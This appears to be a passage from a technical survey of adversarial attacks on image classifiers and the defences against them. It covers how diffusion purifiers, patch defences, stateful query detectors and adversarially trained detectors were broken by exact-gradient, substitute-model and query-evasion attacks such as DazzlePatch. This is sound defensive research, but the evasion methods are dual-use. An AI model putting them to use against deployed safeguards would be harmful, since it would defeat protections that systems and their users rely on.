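
Athalye and colleagues say they bypassed each of the five transformations proposed together, but they report accuracy only for the strongest. They give the budget as 0.005 in one place and 0.05 in another.

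Adversarial training made thermometer encoding look much stronger than it was, because the defence had learned to withstand a weak attack. The combination scored 80% against the attack used in training but only 30% against BPDA, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to look for a more natural image close to the input, also did not improve an adversarially trained classifier.

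The paper that introduced random resizing tested an attack that averaged over a small fixed set of resizings, and dismissed a larger average as "computationally impossible". EOT draws new resizings at every step, so the attack can't become specialised to a fixed set. Its images fooled the classifier in all ten random trials. The same kind of averaging, with ten draws per step, reduced the accuracy of a defence that randomly switches off units inside the network to 0%.

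Defense-GAN resisted these attacks best. It replaces the input with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified images that the generator could produce, so a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged. The actual defence searches for the closest image by gradient descent, which doesn't always find it, and the resulting error disrupts the attack. BPDA succeeded 45% of the time, on MNIST only. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore depends on the search being imperfect.

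### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a defence called DiffPure that uses such a model to clean images. It first mixes the attacked image $x_a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon,$$

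and then runs the denoising process to recover a clean picture for the classifier. The time $t^*$ sets how much noise goes in. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used $t^* = 0.1$, which with the usual noise schedule gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.9. The typical noise is then about 40 brightness levels, compared with an attacker's maximum of 8.

The defence must add enough noise to remove the attack without destroying the object in the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise can only bring the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. The theorem doesn't show that the distributions are close enough at $t^* = 0.1$, where the picture is still recognisable and some of the attacker's change may also survive.

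Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against an adaptive attacker that uses gradients through the whole denoising process. They computed these gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards in time and so avoids storing every step. Under AutoAttack with 20 random draws and a budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained model of the same design without extra training data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, DiffPure kept between 40.93% and 44.39%, depending on the classifier.

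### Better gradients, lower scores

The adjoint method is exact in theory but depends on a numerical solver, whose errors can make the gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced it with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. The resulting gradient is for a slightly different purifier, but it proved much more useful to the attacker.

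Later attacks computed the exact gradient. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used gradient checkpointing, which stores only the image and the noise from each denoising step and recalculates everything else one step at a time during the backward pass. In their test on another purifier, GPU memory use stayed constant regardless of the number of steps, while the running time doubled. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps.

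The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all with the same classifier architecture and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Where the papers report the number of random draws per attack step, it is 20.

| Test | Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD+EOT | Adjoint | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | Approximate stand-in | 81.45% |
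| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD+EOT, 200 steps | Surrogate | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA+EOT | Approximate stand-in | 80.39% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD+EOT, 100 steps | Exact | 43.53% |

Most of the difference came from how the gradient was computed. Lee and Kim's PGD lowered the defence's robust accuracy by 27.5 points more with the surrogate process than with the adjoint method. *ADBM* (2024) reports that exact gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.83%, compared with 71.29% in the original evaluation and 51.13% with Lee and Kim's approach. Even the surrogate process had therefore overestimated the defence's robustness by about five points.

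BPDA worked well on the defences of 2018 but was the weakest attack on DiffPure in both retests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to how much each defence changes the image. The identity function is a good substitute for blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image only slightly, but a poor one for a diffusion purifier, which makes larger, structured changes even to a clean image.

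Other purifiers lost more accuracy than DiffPure. Lee and Kim reduced GDMP, another diffusion purifier, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. DISCO, which is not a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to 0%. Du and colleagues attacked a purifier built on an energy-based model, a network that gives natural-looking images a low score. The purifier changes an image in 1,500 small noisy steps towards lower scores. Its original paper reported 54.90% under BPDA+EOT, but an attack using the exact gradient reduced this to 6.08%. Du and colleagues first had to retrain the model with smoother units, but the retrained version still scored 49.80% under BPDA+EOT, so the new units explain little of the fall.

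On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, the exact attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% on one classifier and 34% on another, down from the original 40.93% and 44.39%. The new figures come from only 100 images. Adversarially trained models of the same two designs scored 37.89% and 39.25% in the comparison by Nie and colleagues, so DiffPure, which had appeared to do better than they did, now does worse. On CIFAR-10, it has gone from about 5 points ahead of adversarial training to more than 20 behind.

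DiffPure did better under the Euclidean norm. Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5. Under the exact attack, accuracy was 70% when the defence cleaned each image once and 77.65% when it averaged the predictions from 50 cleanings.

### When has an attack on a random defence succeeded?

The same attacked image may be misclassified after one cleaning and classified correctly after the next. Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 images, cleaning each image once per trial, and measured accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 cleanings per image, the range narrowed to 55–58.33%.

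Random errors can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Suppose an image is misclassified after 10% of cleanings, and the attacker tests it once after each of 100 steps and stops at the first error. The chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or more than 99.99%. The attacker would record a success, but the classifier would still be right after 90% of fresh cleanings.

This seems to have affected *DiffAttack* (2023), an early attack that saved memory by backpropagating through the purifier in segments. In its original test, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 46.88%. Du and colleagues reran the attack, saved the images and cleaned each one another 50 times. They measured an accuracy of 61.57%, so not every retest lowers the reported figure. Their own exact attack left 42.75% under the same procedure.

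### Tests of newer purifiers

Exact gradients are now practical, but some papers don't use them. *NADD* (2026), which introduces a new diffusion purifier, relies on the surrogate process with 20 draws. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA+EOT on sound recordings because backpropagating through the purifier would take too much computation. The researchers left one competing purifier out of the adaptive test because it needs three diffusion passes per evaluation. On images, DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA was nearly twice its accuracy under exact gradients. The gap might be smaller for audio, but a result from BPDA alone can't show that.

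*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes a more careful test, on web pages shown to AI agents. The attack differentiates exactly through every denoising step, averages over noise draws, and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. To check whether the attack had run for long enough, the researchers continued it to 180 steps on 20 shopping pages and added a restart with Auto-PGD. One purifier's score fell by another 2.5 points and a second's by 15, with an uncertainty range of 2.5 to 30. The second purifier's original score was therefore probably too high, even with exact gradients.

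They also raised the budget to 128/255, enough for an attacker to turn any page plain grey. The two purifiers still scored 30% and 35% on ten pages. Unless an agent could score that much by guessing, the attack failed to find changes that would have worked.

*TARO* (2026) points out a further problem with attacking purifiers that clean an image by optimisation. Such a purifier calculates its own gradient at each cleaning step. The attacker has to work out how that inner gradient changes with the input, which requires second derivatives. The usual software settings treat the inner gradient as a constant, so the attack runs without an error message but uses the wrong gradient.

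A purifier that makes neighbouring pixels more alike shows the effect. Let $a$ and $b$ be two pixels, and let the purifier take one step of 0.4 down the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)^2$. The cleaned pixels are

$$a' = 0.6a + 0.4b, \qquad b' = 0.4a + 0.6b.$$

Suppose the classifier's score is $s = a' - 0.5b'$. In terms of the original pixels, $s = 0.4a + 0.1b$, so the attacker should raise both. If the attacker's software treats the inner gradient as a constant, it returns the gradient of $a - 0.5b$ instead, and the attack lowers the second pixel. With a budget of 1, the correct attack raises the score by 0.5 and the broken one by 0.3. The broken attack is in effect BPDA with the identity as its stand-in, even if the researcher believes it is an exact white-box attack.

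### Are randomness and cost real obstacles?

A defender could argue that a defence is still useful if it makes attacks slow and unreliable. These attacks certainly require a lot of computation. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step on a purifier with 100 denoising steps needs 200,000 denoising steps for one image, before counting the backward passes. Du and colleagues say that attacks of this kind can take several days. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on a weaker diffusion purifier with only nine steps. The attack reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1% on 64 images that were initially classified correctly. It took two days on two A100 graphics processors, or 1.5 processor-hours per image.

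This much computation is manageable for an attacker with a single valuable target, but it is a heavy burden for a researcher who must attack hundreds of images to measure each defence's accuracy. It therefore hinders testing more than it hinders a determined attacker, which helps to explain why so many purifiers had high published scores for so long. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is right when measuring robust accuracy. A service that faces thousands of casual attackers might still gain something from slowing them down, but it would have to run the purifier on all its legitimate traffic too.

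Randomness may protect DiffPure less than early tests suggested. When Nie and colleagues made its denoising stage deterministic, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, and they suggest that a purifier with less randomness is more vulnerable. But the exact attack later cut the random version's accuracy to 43.53%, removing nearly all of its apparent advantage. Exact gradients might also lower the deterministic version's accuracy, in which case randomness would still provide some protection. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes concern that the randomness may hide gradients from the tester.

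DiffPure still classifies about four in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest of these attacks, whereas accuracy fell to 0% for thermometer encoding and random resizing. Randomness may also help against an attacker who has no gradients and must learn from repeated queries.

### Defences that adjust themselves

Dent, the self-adjusting defence by Wang and colleagues, chooses its updates to lower the entropy of the predictions,

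$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Entropy is low when the classifier is confident. For two classes it is 0.67 when the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and 0.33 when they are 90% and 10%. A version called dent+ adjusts the classifier separately for each image rather than once per batch. On the CIFAR-10 model that dent had brought to 74.7%, dent+ reached 82.3% under AutoAttack, only about seven points below the model's accuracy on clean images.

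Lowering entropy doesn't in itself correct a mistake. If the classifier gives an attacked image of a dog a 60% probability of being a cat, dent will tend to raise that probability. Wang and colleagues attribute dent's benefit partly to what they call the "last move advantage". The attacker calculates a gradient from the classifier's current state, but dent then changes the classifier before it classifies the new image, so the gradient is out of date.

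But an attacker who knows the update rule can predict that move and include it in the gradient, as with an optimisation-based purifier. Wang and colleagues designed two attacks against dent. One prepares the images against the original classifier with dent switched off, and the other mixes attacked and clean images in the same batch. Neither differentiates through dent's updates, so the high scores may be partly due to the attacker using a less accurate gradient than was possible.

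That has happened to another defence of this general type, SODEF, which processes each input by solving a differential equation. SODEF appeared to raise a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim backpropagated through it directly and measured 49.28%, so the defence had made the classifier easier to attack. Given this result and the poor results of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues retested, a gain as large as dent's is hard to accept without an attack on the updates themselves.

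### Cleaning away patches

A patch attack changes only a small area of the picture, but can change it by any amount. The usual target is an object detector, a network that finds and labels objects. A printed patch can make the detector miss the person holding it. Most defences try to find the patch and remove or cover it before the picture reaches the detector.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 such defences. They made 94 patches with 13 attacks on 11 object detectors and pasted them into 94,000 images. To make a patch work at different sizes and angles, the attacker averages over random transformations, as in EOT. The researchers measured how well the detectors still found people using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed people and false alarms.

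| Defence | How it works | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.74 | – |
| SAC | Finds the patch's outline with a segmentation network | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| PAD | Also segments the patch | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| DIFFender | Uses a generative model | 56.23 | 11.98 |
| NutNet | Uses a generative model | 76.53 | 55.79 |

PAD did well, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car or a live camera. How accurately a defence located the patch was also a poor predictor of how well it protected the object detectors. Of the defences, NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet protected the detectors best despite being only average at locating patches.

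All of these scores come from patches made to fool only the object detectors. An adaptive attacker would also choose a patch that the defence fails to find or remove. Zheng and colleagues tested such attacks separately and concluded that they can "substantially bypass existing defenses". The defences that resisted them relatively well used complex or random models, or looked for properties common to all patches.

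The last group is the more encouraging, because a patch that must lack those properties may also be less effective. Complexity and randomness are weaker grounds for confidence, because they made DiffPure seem robust until researchers could compute its gradients. A patch defence that relies on them needs a test with exact gradients, averaged over enough random draws, before its score is good evidence of robustness.

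## What can an attacker do without seeing the defence?

An attacker who can't see a detector can train a substitute and attack that, or send the real system many inputs and learn from its outputs. Images that fool a substitute usually fool the real detector too. Learning from outputs is slower and has had mixed results. Stateful defences are designed to stop this by checking for runs of similar inputs, but researchers have found ways past several of them.

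### Is it fair to assume that the attacker knows the detector?

Attacks that follow a detector's gradient assume the attacker has its weights. This may assume too much, because, as Metzen and colleagues note, even a detector's output can stay inside the system. A company could keep the classifier and the detector on its own servers and never publish the detector's design.

Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence must remain secure against an attacker who knows how it works. One reason is that secrets leak, and a detector is harder to replace than a password. The defender would have to train a new detector, and images that fooled the old one might also fool its replacement.

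A detector's output is also hard to hide completely. If the system refuses to answer or hands control to a person, the attacker can see that the detector rejected the input.

### Attacking a substitute

Carlini and Wagner tested how much hiding a detector helps. They split the training images in half, trained one copy of the defence on each half, and gave the attacker full access to only one copy. The attacker made images that fooled that copy, and the researchers tried them on the hidden one. When the detector was separate from the classifier, the attacker still had full access to the classifier.

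The table gives success rates on MNIST, with the mean Euclidean size of the change where the paper reports it.

| What the detector uses | Full knowledge | Substitute | Substitute, with a larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra output class in the classifier | 100% (2.26) | 98% (5.3) | – |
| A network that examines the classifier's features (Metzen and colleagues) | – | 84% | 98% (28% larger) |
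| How much predictions vary when random units are off | 98% (3.68) | 90% | 98% (4.23) |

According to the paper, the test of Metzen and colleagues' detector used MNIST, which is odd because the paper's other tests of this detector used CIFAR-10.

In the first row, hiding the defended classifier more than doubles the change that the attacker needs, mostly because even a classifier with no detector is harder to attack when its weights are secret. Against a hidden classifier with no detector, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with a mean change of 5.1, so adding the detector increased the change by only 4%.

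The larger changes in the last column help because two detectors trained on different images reject slightly different inputs. An image that only just passes one may fail the other. If the attacker pushes the image further past the first detector's threshold, it is more likely to pass both.

The 84% figure also suggests that replacing a leaked detector would give little protection. If the new detector differed from the old one about as much as these two copies differed, most of the old attack images would still work.

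One detector, which checks how typical an image's features are of its predicted class, was even easier to copy. The attacker built a copy from 5% of the training data, while the defender used the other 95%. The attack didn't need to change the image any more than it did with full knowledge of the defence.

Keeping the defence secret made the detector that switches off random units only slightly harder to attack, because an attacker with full knowledge already had to fool many random versions of the classifier. Carlini and Wagner count this in the defence's favour, since an attack with full knowledge is nearly as hard as one without. On CIFAR-10, an image must be changed about four times as much to transfer to another model as to fool only a known one.

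These experiments favoured the attacker, because the substitute had the same design as the real defence and was trained on images from the same dataset. An attacker who had to guess the design, or who had no similar images, would probably do worse.

### Treating a rejection as another answer

An attacker without a substitute model can query the real system. Score-based attacks use the probability of each class, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. In a decision-based attack, the attacker finds a point where a small change to the image alters the label, then tries many random changes nearby and uses the resulting labels to estimate the gradient's direction. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) notes that such attacks often need tens of thousands of queries.

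This scheme can also handle a detector, because the attacker can treat "rejected" as one more label, as in Carlini and Wagner's combined network. But here the attacker doesn't need a formula for the detector or a gradient through it.

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, tried this on their own detector. They treat a residual network as moving an image through space, one step per block. The detector records the average squared size of each step and the cosine of the angle between the step and a fixed direction. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, then classifies the steps as normal or abnormal.

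They also trained a regularised version of the classifier with a penalty on the total squared size of the steps, which should make clean images follow similar paths and adversarial ones stand out more. When trained and tested on the same attack, the detector caught at least 97.7% of successful adversarial images for each of seven fixed attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer classifier.

For the adaptive test, Karkar and colleagues started with Carlini-Wagner images that fooled the classifier but not the detector. They ran HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, from each image, with a limit of 50 iterations and 10,000 evaluations. The attack succeeded if the final image kept its wrong label and the detector accepted it. The table compares their detector with the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from typical ones, adjusted for how much features normally vary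 in each direction.

| Detector | Ordinary classifier | Regularised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Karkar and colleagues | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.7% | 12.9% |

On the ordinary classifier, the attack got about 280 of 1,700 previously detected images past the new detector.

The second attack used knowledge of which features the detector examines. It first searched for feature values that the random forest would accept. It then searched for an image that produced similar values, still fooled the classifier and stayed close to the original. With the regularised classifier, this worked on 14% of the detected images, about twice as often as the decision-based attack.

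Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection falls to 85% at worst. That matches the second attack on the regularised classifier, but the first attack reduced detection to below 84% on the ordinary one. Detection could fall much further. A random forest has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a feature usually leaves every tree's vote the same, and the researchers acknowledge that an attack designed for random forests might do better. However, they did not attack their best version, which adds a separate detector for each predicted class and should be harder to fool.

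With a 16.5% attack success rate, the defence offers some protection if the attacker needs one particular image to get through. But an attacker with a hundred suitable images would expect about 16 to succeed.

Attackers can also adapt to a defence they know only from its output scores. One such defence, AAA, keeps the predicted label but alters the scores so that a change that helps the attack often appears to hurt it. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, defeated part of this protection by reversing the direction of the search whenever it stalled. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. This result isn't direct evidence about detectors, because AAA changes outputs rather than inspecting or cleaning inputs. But Fu and colleagues describe adaptive black-box attacks as largely underexplored, so low success rates against other defences may partly reflect a lack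 of effort.

### Looking for runs of similar queries

A stateful defence records past inputs and flags a new one that is too similar to an earlier one. This makes it easy to notice an attack that tries thousands of slight variations of one picture. The defence offers little protection against images made on a substitute model, since the attacker may need to send only the finished image.

An early stateful defence compared queries within each user's account, so an attacker could avoid it by using several accounts. Blacklight, a later defence, keeps one record for all accounts. It rounds the pixel values of each image, divides the image into short stretches of pixels and stores fingerprints of some of them. Blacklight treats any image that shares many fingerprints with an earlier one as suspicious.

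Innocent users also send similar pictures. Lee and colleagues ran Blacklight on 100 sequences of successive frames from fixed cameras. It flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings.

They designed a detector with a second stage to avoid these false alarms. For each run of similar images, the second stage tests whether the probability of the class predicted for the first image changes in a regular pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. In the same test, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the camera sequences. A camera filming an object slowly leaving the frame might still produce a drift.

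### Can an attacker make the queries look different?

Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), an attack from 2023, first probes a stateful defence to learn how different two queries must be to avoid detection. It then adjusts an existing attack so that its queries differ by at least that much.

Lee and colleagues tested OARS on the first stage of their detector with 20 images from CIFAR-10 and 20 from ImageNet, allowing 50,000 queries per image. They combined it with two decision-based attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack. Neither produced an adversarial example. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, the same attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of images respectively, after averages of about 23,000 and 41,000 queries.

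The paper's results table gives a success rate of 0%, but according to its discussion, OARS does produce adversarial examples, only with so much noise that the attack loses its purpose. The noise levels OARS found were higher than for Blacklight. With HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, pixels changed by up to about 14 brightness levels, compared with 6.5 for Blacklight.

Either version is fairly weak evidence of robustness. An attack that fails on all 20 images could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. OARS also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although earlier work had used it to expose weaknesses in Blacklight, so the attack may have been poorly tuned or had too few queries. Even without a defence, these attacks needed between 20,000 and 35,000 queries.

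In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested three other defences. OARS had a claimed success rate of 0% against each of them. GWAD looks for patterns in how successive queries change. QPA links similar queries into graphs and looks for suspicious graphs. AdvQDet compares images using an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. The encoder is trained to produce similar lists for an image and its altered versions.

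The attacker could see class scores and used Square Attack, which changes random square areas of the image and keeps the changes that help. GWAD failed against the standard version of this attack. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 8,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 63.8% when it could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale (a maximum-norm limit), and on 99.8% when the limit was 0.05. The paper that introduced GWAD used a Euclidean limit instead, but nearly all the successful images at the 0.01 limit also met that one.

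The norm mattered much more for QPA. Square Attack succeeded on 1% of images under the Euclidean norm, but on 32.5% under the maximum norm with a budget of 0.05.

AdvQDet was the hardest defence to evade. OARS got only its first three queries past it and never succeeded. Ali and colleagues therefore designed DazzlePatch, which places the centre of the target picture inside a different photograph for every query. This makes the queries look less alike while the attacker gradually alters the centre. The attacker then restores the original border so that the final image stays within the budget.

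Each run used 700 queries on each of 200 ImageNet images. The researchers repeated the attack from new random starting points, clearing AdvQDet's record of past queries each time. This simulates an attacker who waits for the record to be cleared, since these defences can't store queries forever. QPA, for example, clears its record every 24 hours. The table shows the share of images on which the attack had succeeded by the end of each stage. The budget rises in later stages.

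| Total runs | Budget | Square Attack | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch against AdvQDet with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The 75.5% in the last row took up to 15,400 queries per image and a large perturbation budget of about 23 brightness levels. The AdvQDet paper used a budget of 0.05, so 39% is the fairer figure to compare with its claim of complete robustness.

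In the last column, the system randomly crops and resizes each input. Cropping removes some of the unrelated border, so the queries look more alike and AdvQDet detects more of them. Random cropping and resizing cut the final success rate by 26.5 percentage points. A stronger version of DazzlePatch with 5,000 queries raised success in a single run from 11% to 17% at the smallest budget. Ali and colleagues did not repeat that version over many runs, so an attacker may be able to exceed 49% against the combined defence.

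The tailored attack, DazzlePatch, wasn't always the best choice. Against QPA, after 15 runs with a budget of 0.09, it succeeded on 87.5% of images, while Square Attack with many squares succeeded on 96%. But DazzlePatch triggered detections on 2.6% of queries, compared with 10.7% for Square Attack, which would matter if the defender banned suspicious accounts.

AdvQDet also raises false alarms on benign inputs. When it detects an attack, it returns its stored answer for the most similar earlier image, so a false alarm can produce a wrong label. On a set of German road signs, it wrongly matched 99.5% of 80 km/h signs as variants of signs from other classes. A stricter similarity threshold reduced this to 72.6%, which is still far too high for a car that must read speed limits.

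The two studies tested different defences, so their results don't contradict each other. But all three defences in the study by Ali and colleagues had resisted OARS before other attacks succeeded against them. The failure of OARS against Lee and colleagues' detector therefore doesn't show that the detector would withstand a different attack. Lee and colleagues argue that any adaptive attack on their detector would need excessive noise, but they tested only a few such attacks.

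DazzlePatch would be a useful next test for that detector. The detector's first stage compares small areas of each picture, so it might match the unchanged centre despite the new border. But changing the border also changes the classifier's probabilities from one query to the next, which could hide the drift that the second stage looks for.

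## Can a detector be trained to withstand adaptive attacks?

Training a detector on attacks designed to evade it makes it much harder to evade, at least with similar attacks. It is less clear how robust this training can make a detector. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that anyone with a detector that withstands changes of a given size could, in principle, build a classifier that withstands changes half as large. Most of the detection claims the paper examined would imply classifiers far better than any known at the time.

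### Training as a contest

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues introduced dynamic adversary training, which attacks the detector while it is still learning. Later work describes such training as a contest between an inner attack, which searches for the input change that most increases the detector's error, and an outer update, which then adjusts the detector's weights to reduce that error.

A made-up cat detector shows how the contest between detector and attacker can end. It measures a single feature and accepts an image as a cat if its value is above a threshold. Real cats have values of 6, 7 and 8, other animals have values of 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker can raise any value by 2.

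With unaltered training images, a threshold of 4 separates the two groups perfectly. But the inner attack can raise an animal's value from 3 to 5, and the detector then accepts it. The attacked animals now have values of 3, 4 and 5, so the outer update moves the threshold to 5.5, where the detector accepts every cat and rejects every attacked animal.

If the attacker could raise values by 4, the attacked animals would reach 5, 6 and 7. A threshold high enough to reject them all would also reject two of the three cats. More training couldn't fix this, but a detector that measured a better feature might.

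In a real network, the inner attack has to use gradients to search for the most damaging change. If it misses that change, the outer update can't correct for it.

### One detector for each class

Yin and colleagues give each class its own detector. The classifier predicts a class $k$, and that class's detector, $h_k$, then outputs a value near 1 if the image looks like a genuine member of the class.

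Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the classifier calls it a cat. A single detector for all classes would have to accept the original picture and reject the altered one, although the two are nearly identical. The cat detector can reject both, because neither shows a cat.

Training adjusts each detector to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \text{ not in } k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(h_k(x+\delta),\, 0)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \text{ in } k}\big[L(h_k(x),\, 1)\big],$$

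where $L$ is a loss such as the cross-entropy. The maximum in the first term is the inner attack, which alters images from other classes until they resemble class $k$ as closely as possible. The second term uses unaltered images of class $k$. Yin and colleagues call this asymmetrical adversarial training, because the attack changes only the images from other classes. A later version of the paper uses the name generative adversarial training.

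A real attacker must also make the classifier predict class $k$. The inner attack doesn't have this constraint, so its worst case is at least as bad as a real attacker's. Yin and colleagues say that their method gives a performance guarantee. That would hold if the inner attack always found the worst change, but they use PGD, which may not find it, so the true worst-case loss could be higher than the loss they measure.

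The detectors can also replace the classifier. In this version, which Yin and colleagues call generative, the system runs every detector on the image and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. It rejects the image if that score is too low.

### How well did the detectors hold up?

Yin and colleagues attacked individual detectors with PGD, then repeated the attack with many more steps. The table gives the AUCs. Perturbation budgets are in the maximum norm, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

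| Detector | Budget | AUC, shorter attack | AUC, longer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 0 | 0.3 | 0.9996 (200 steps) | 0.9996 (2,000 steps) |
| MNIST, digit 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 (200 steps) | 0.998 (2,000 steps) |
| CIFAR-10, first class | 8/255 | 0.923 (40 steps) | 0.920 (500 steps) |
| CIFAR-10, second class | 8/255 | 0.955 (40 steps) | 0.950 (500 steps) |
| ImageNet, dogs | 0.02 | 0.972 (40 steps) | 0.969 (200 steps) |

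Running the attacks for longer made almost no difference, so the detectors had learned to resist more than just a short search. A different kind of attack could still succeed.

The training step size also mattered. On CIFAR-10, the inner attack took 40 steps of half a brightness level. Detectors trained with the step size that Mądry and colleagues had used for their robust classifier were not robust.

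An attacker who faces the whole system must fool both the classifier and the corresponding detector. Yin and colleagues first tried Carlini and Wagner's combined network, but the search tended to get stuck: the classifier switched between right and wrong answers while the detectors still firmly rejected the image. They then pursued one goal at a time, a rule Bryniarski and colleagues later used in selective gradient descent. The resulting attack was the most effective against the classifier and detectors together. On MNIST, the system caught every image from an attack that targeted only the classifier.

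The researchers also measured how large a change the attacker needed to get every image past the detector, with thresholds that accepted 95% of clean images. For the generative version on MNIST, the mean Euclidean change was 4.40 or 5.65, depending on the training budget. It was 3.68 for the dropout detector, the hardest to break in Carlini and Wagner's tests. On CIFAR-10, the required change rose from 1.1 to 1.5. A change of 1.5 is about seven brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly.

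The improvement is easier to achieve on MNIST than on photographs, because most pixels in these digits are nearly black or nearly white, and a budget below 0.5 can't turn one into the other. At a budget of 0.4, the robust classifier of Mądry and colleagues, trained for 0.3, was wrong 94% of the time, while the generative version trained for the same budget still resisted attack. On CIFAR-10, the two had similar error rates under attack, and the robust classifier's was 53% at a budget of 8/255.

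One result did carry over to photographs. Images that fooled the generative version tended to show visible features of the wrong class. To pass as a particular digit, for example, an attacked image had to start looking like that digit. A person might notice such an attack, and for some images the system's answer is no longer obviously wrong.

The main practical drawback is the amount of computation, because every class needs its own detector and every detector needs its own series of attacks. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues tested the robustness of only the dog detector.

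The inventors also designed these attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. An inventor's failure to break a defence is therefore weak evidence that nobody else can.

### Comparing an image with a picture of its class

*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) presents a detector that checks the classifier's answer against a picture. Bag of words (BoW) is an older technique that describes an image by comparing its parts with a fixed set of typical features, called codewords. In this detector, a generative network produces a picture for each codeword.

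The classifier finds the codeword that best matches the image. A second network then compares the image with that codeword's picture and rejects the image if the two seem to show different classes. If an attacker alters a photo of a shirt so that the classifier labels it a shoe, the codeword's picture should show a shoe, and the second network should detect the mismatch.

In one of two attacks that took the detector into account, the attacker knew how the detector worked but didn't have its weights, and tried to keep the altered image's codeword description close to the original's. The detector still had an AUC of about 0.96 to 0.97 on three datasets. But this attack never used the detector's output, so it was a fairly indirect way to evade detection.

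The other attack had access to every network. It first fooled the classifier, then adjusted the image until the detector's features for it resembled those of the wrong codeword's picture. A version based on the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time on both datasets in this test, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), while a version based on FGSM almost never did.

Nakka and Salzmann then trained the detector on new attacks generated as it learned. On 1,000 test samples, the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner version fell from 100% to 8.0% on MNIST and to 27.2% on Fashion-MNIST.

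This is a large improvement for a detector that had failed completely, but a better attack might regain much of the lost success rate. In its second stage, the attack is guided only by the detector's features and a penalty for moving too far from the image that fooled the classifier, so it has no direct way to restore the misclassification if the image stops fooling the classifier. The attack also has no fixed budget, so its success rate depends partly on how heavily it penalises large changes.

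### From a detector to a classifier

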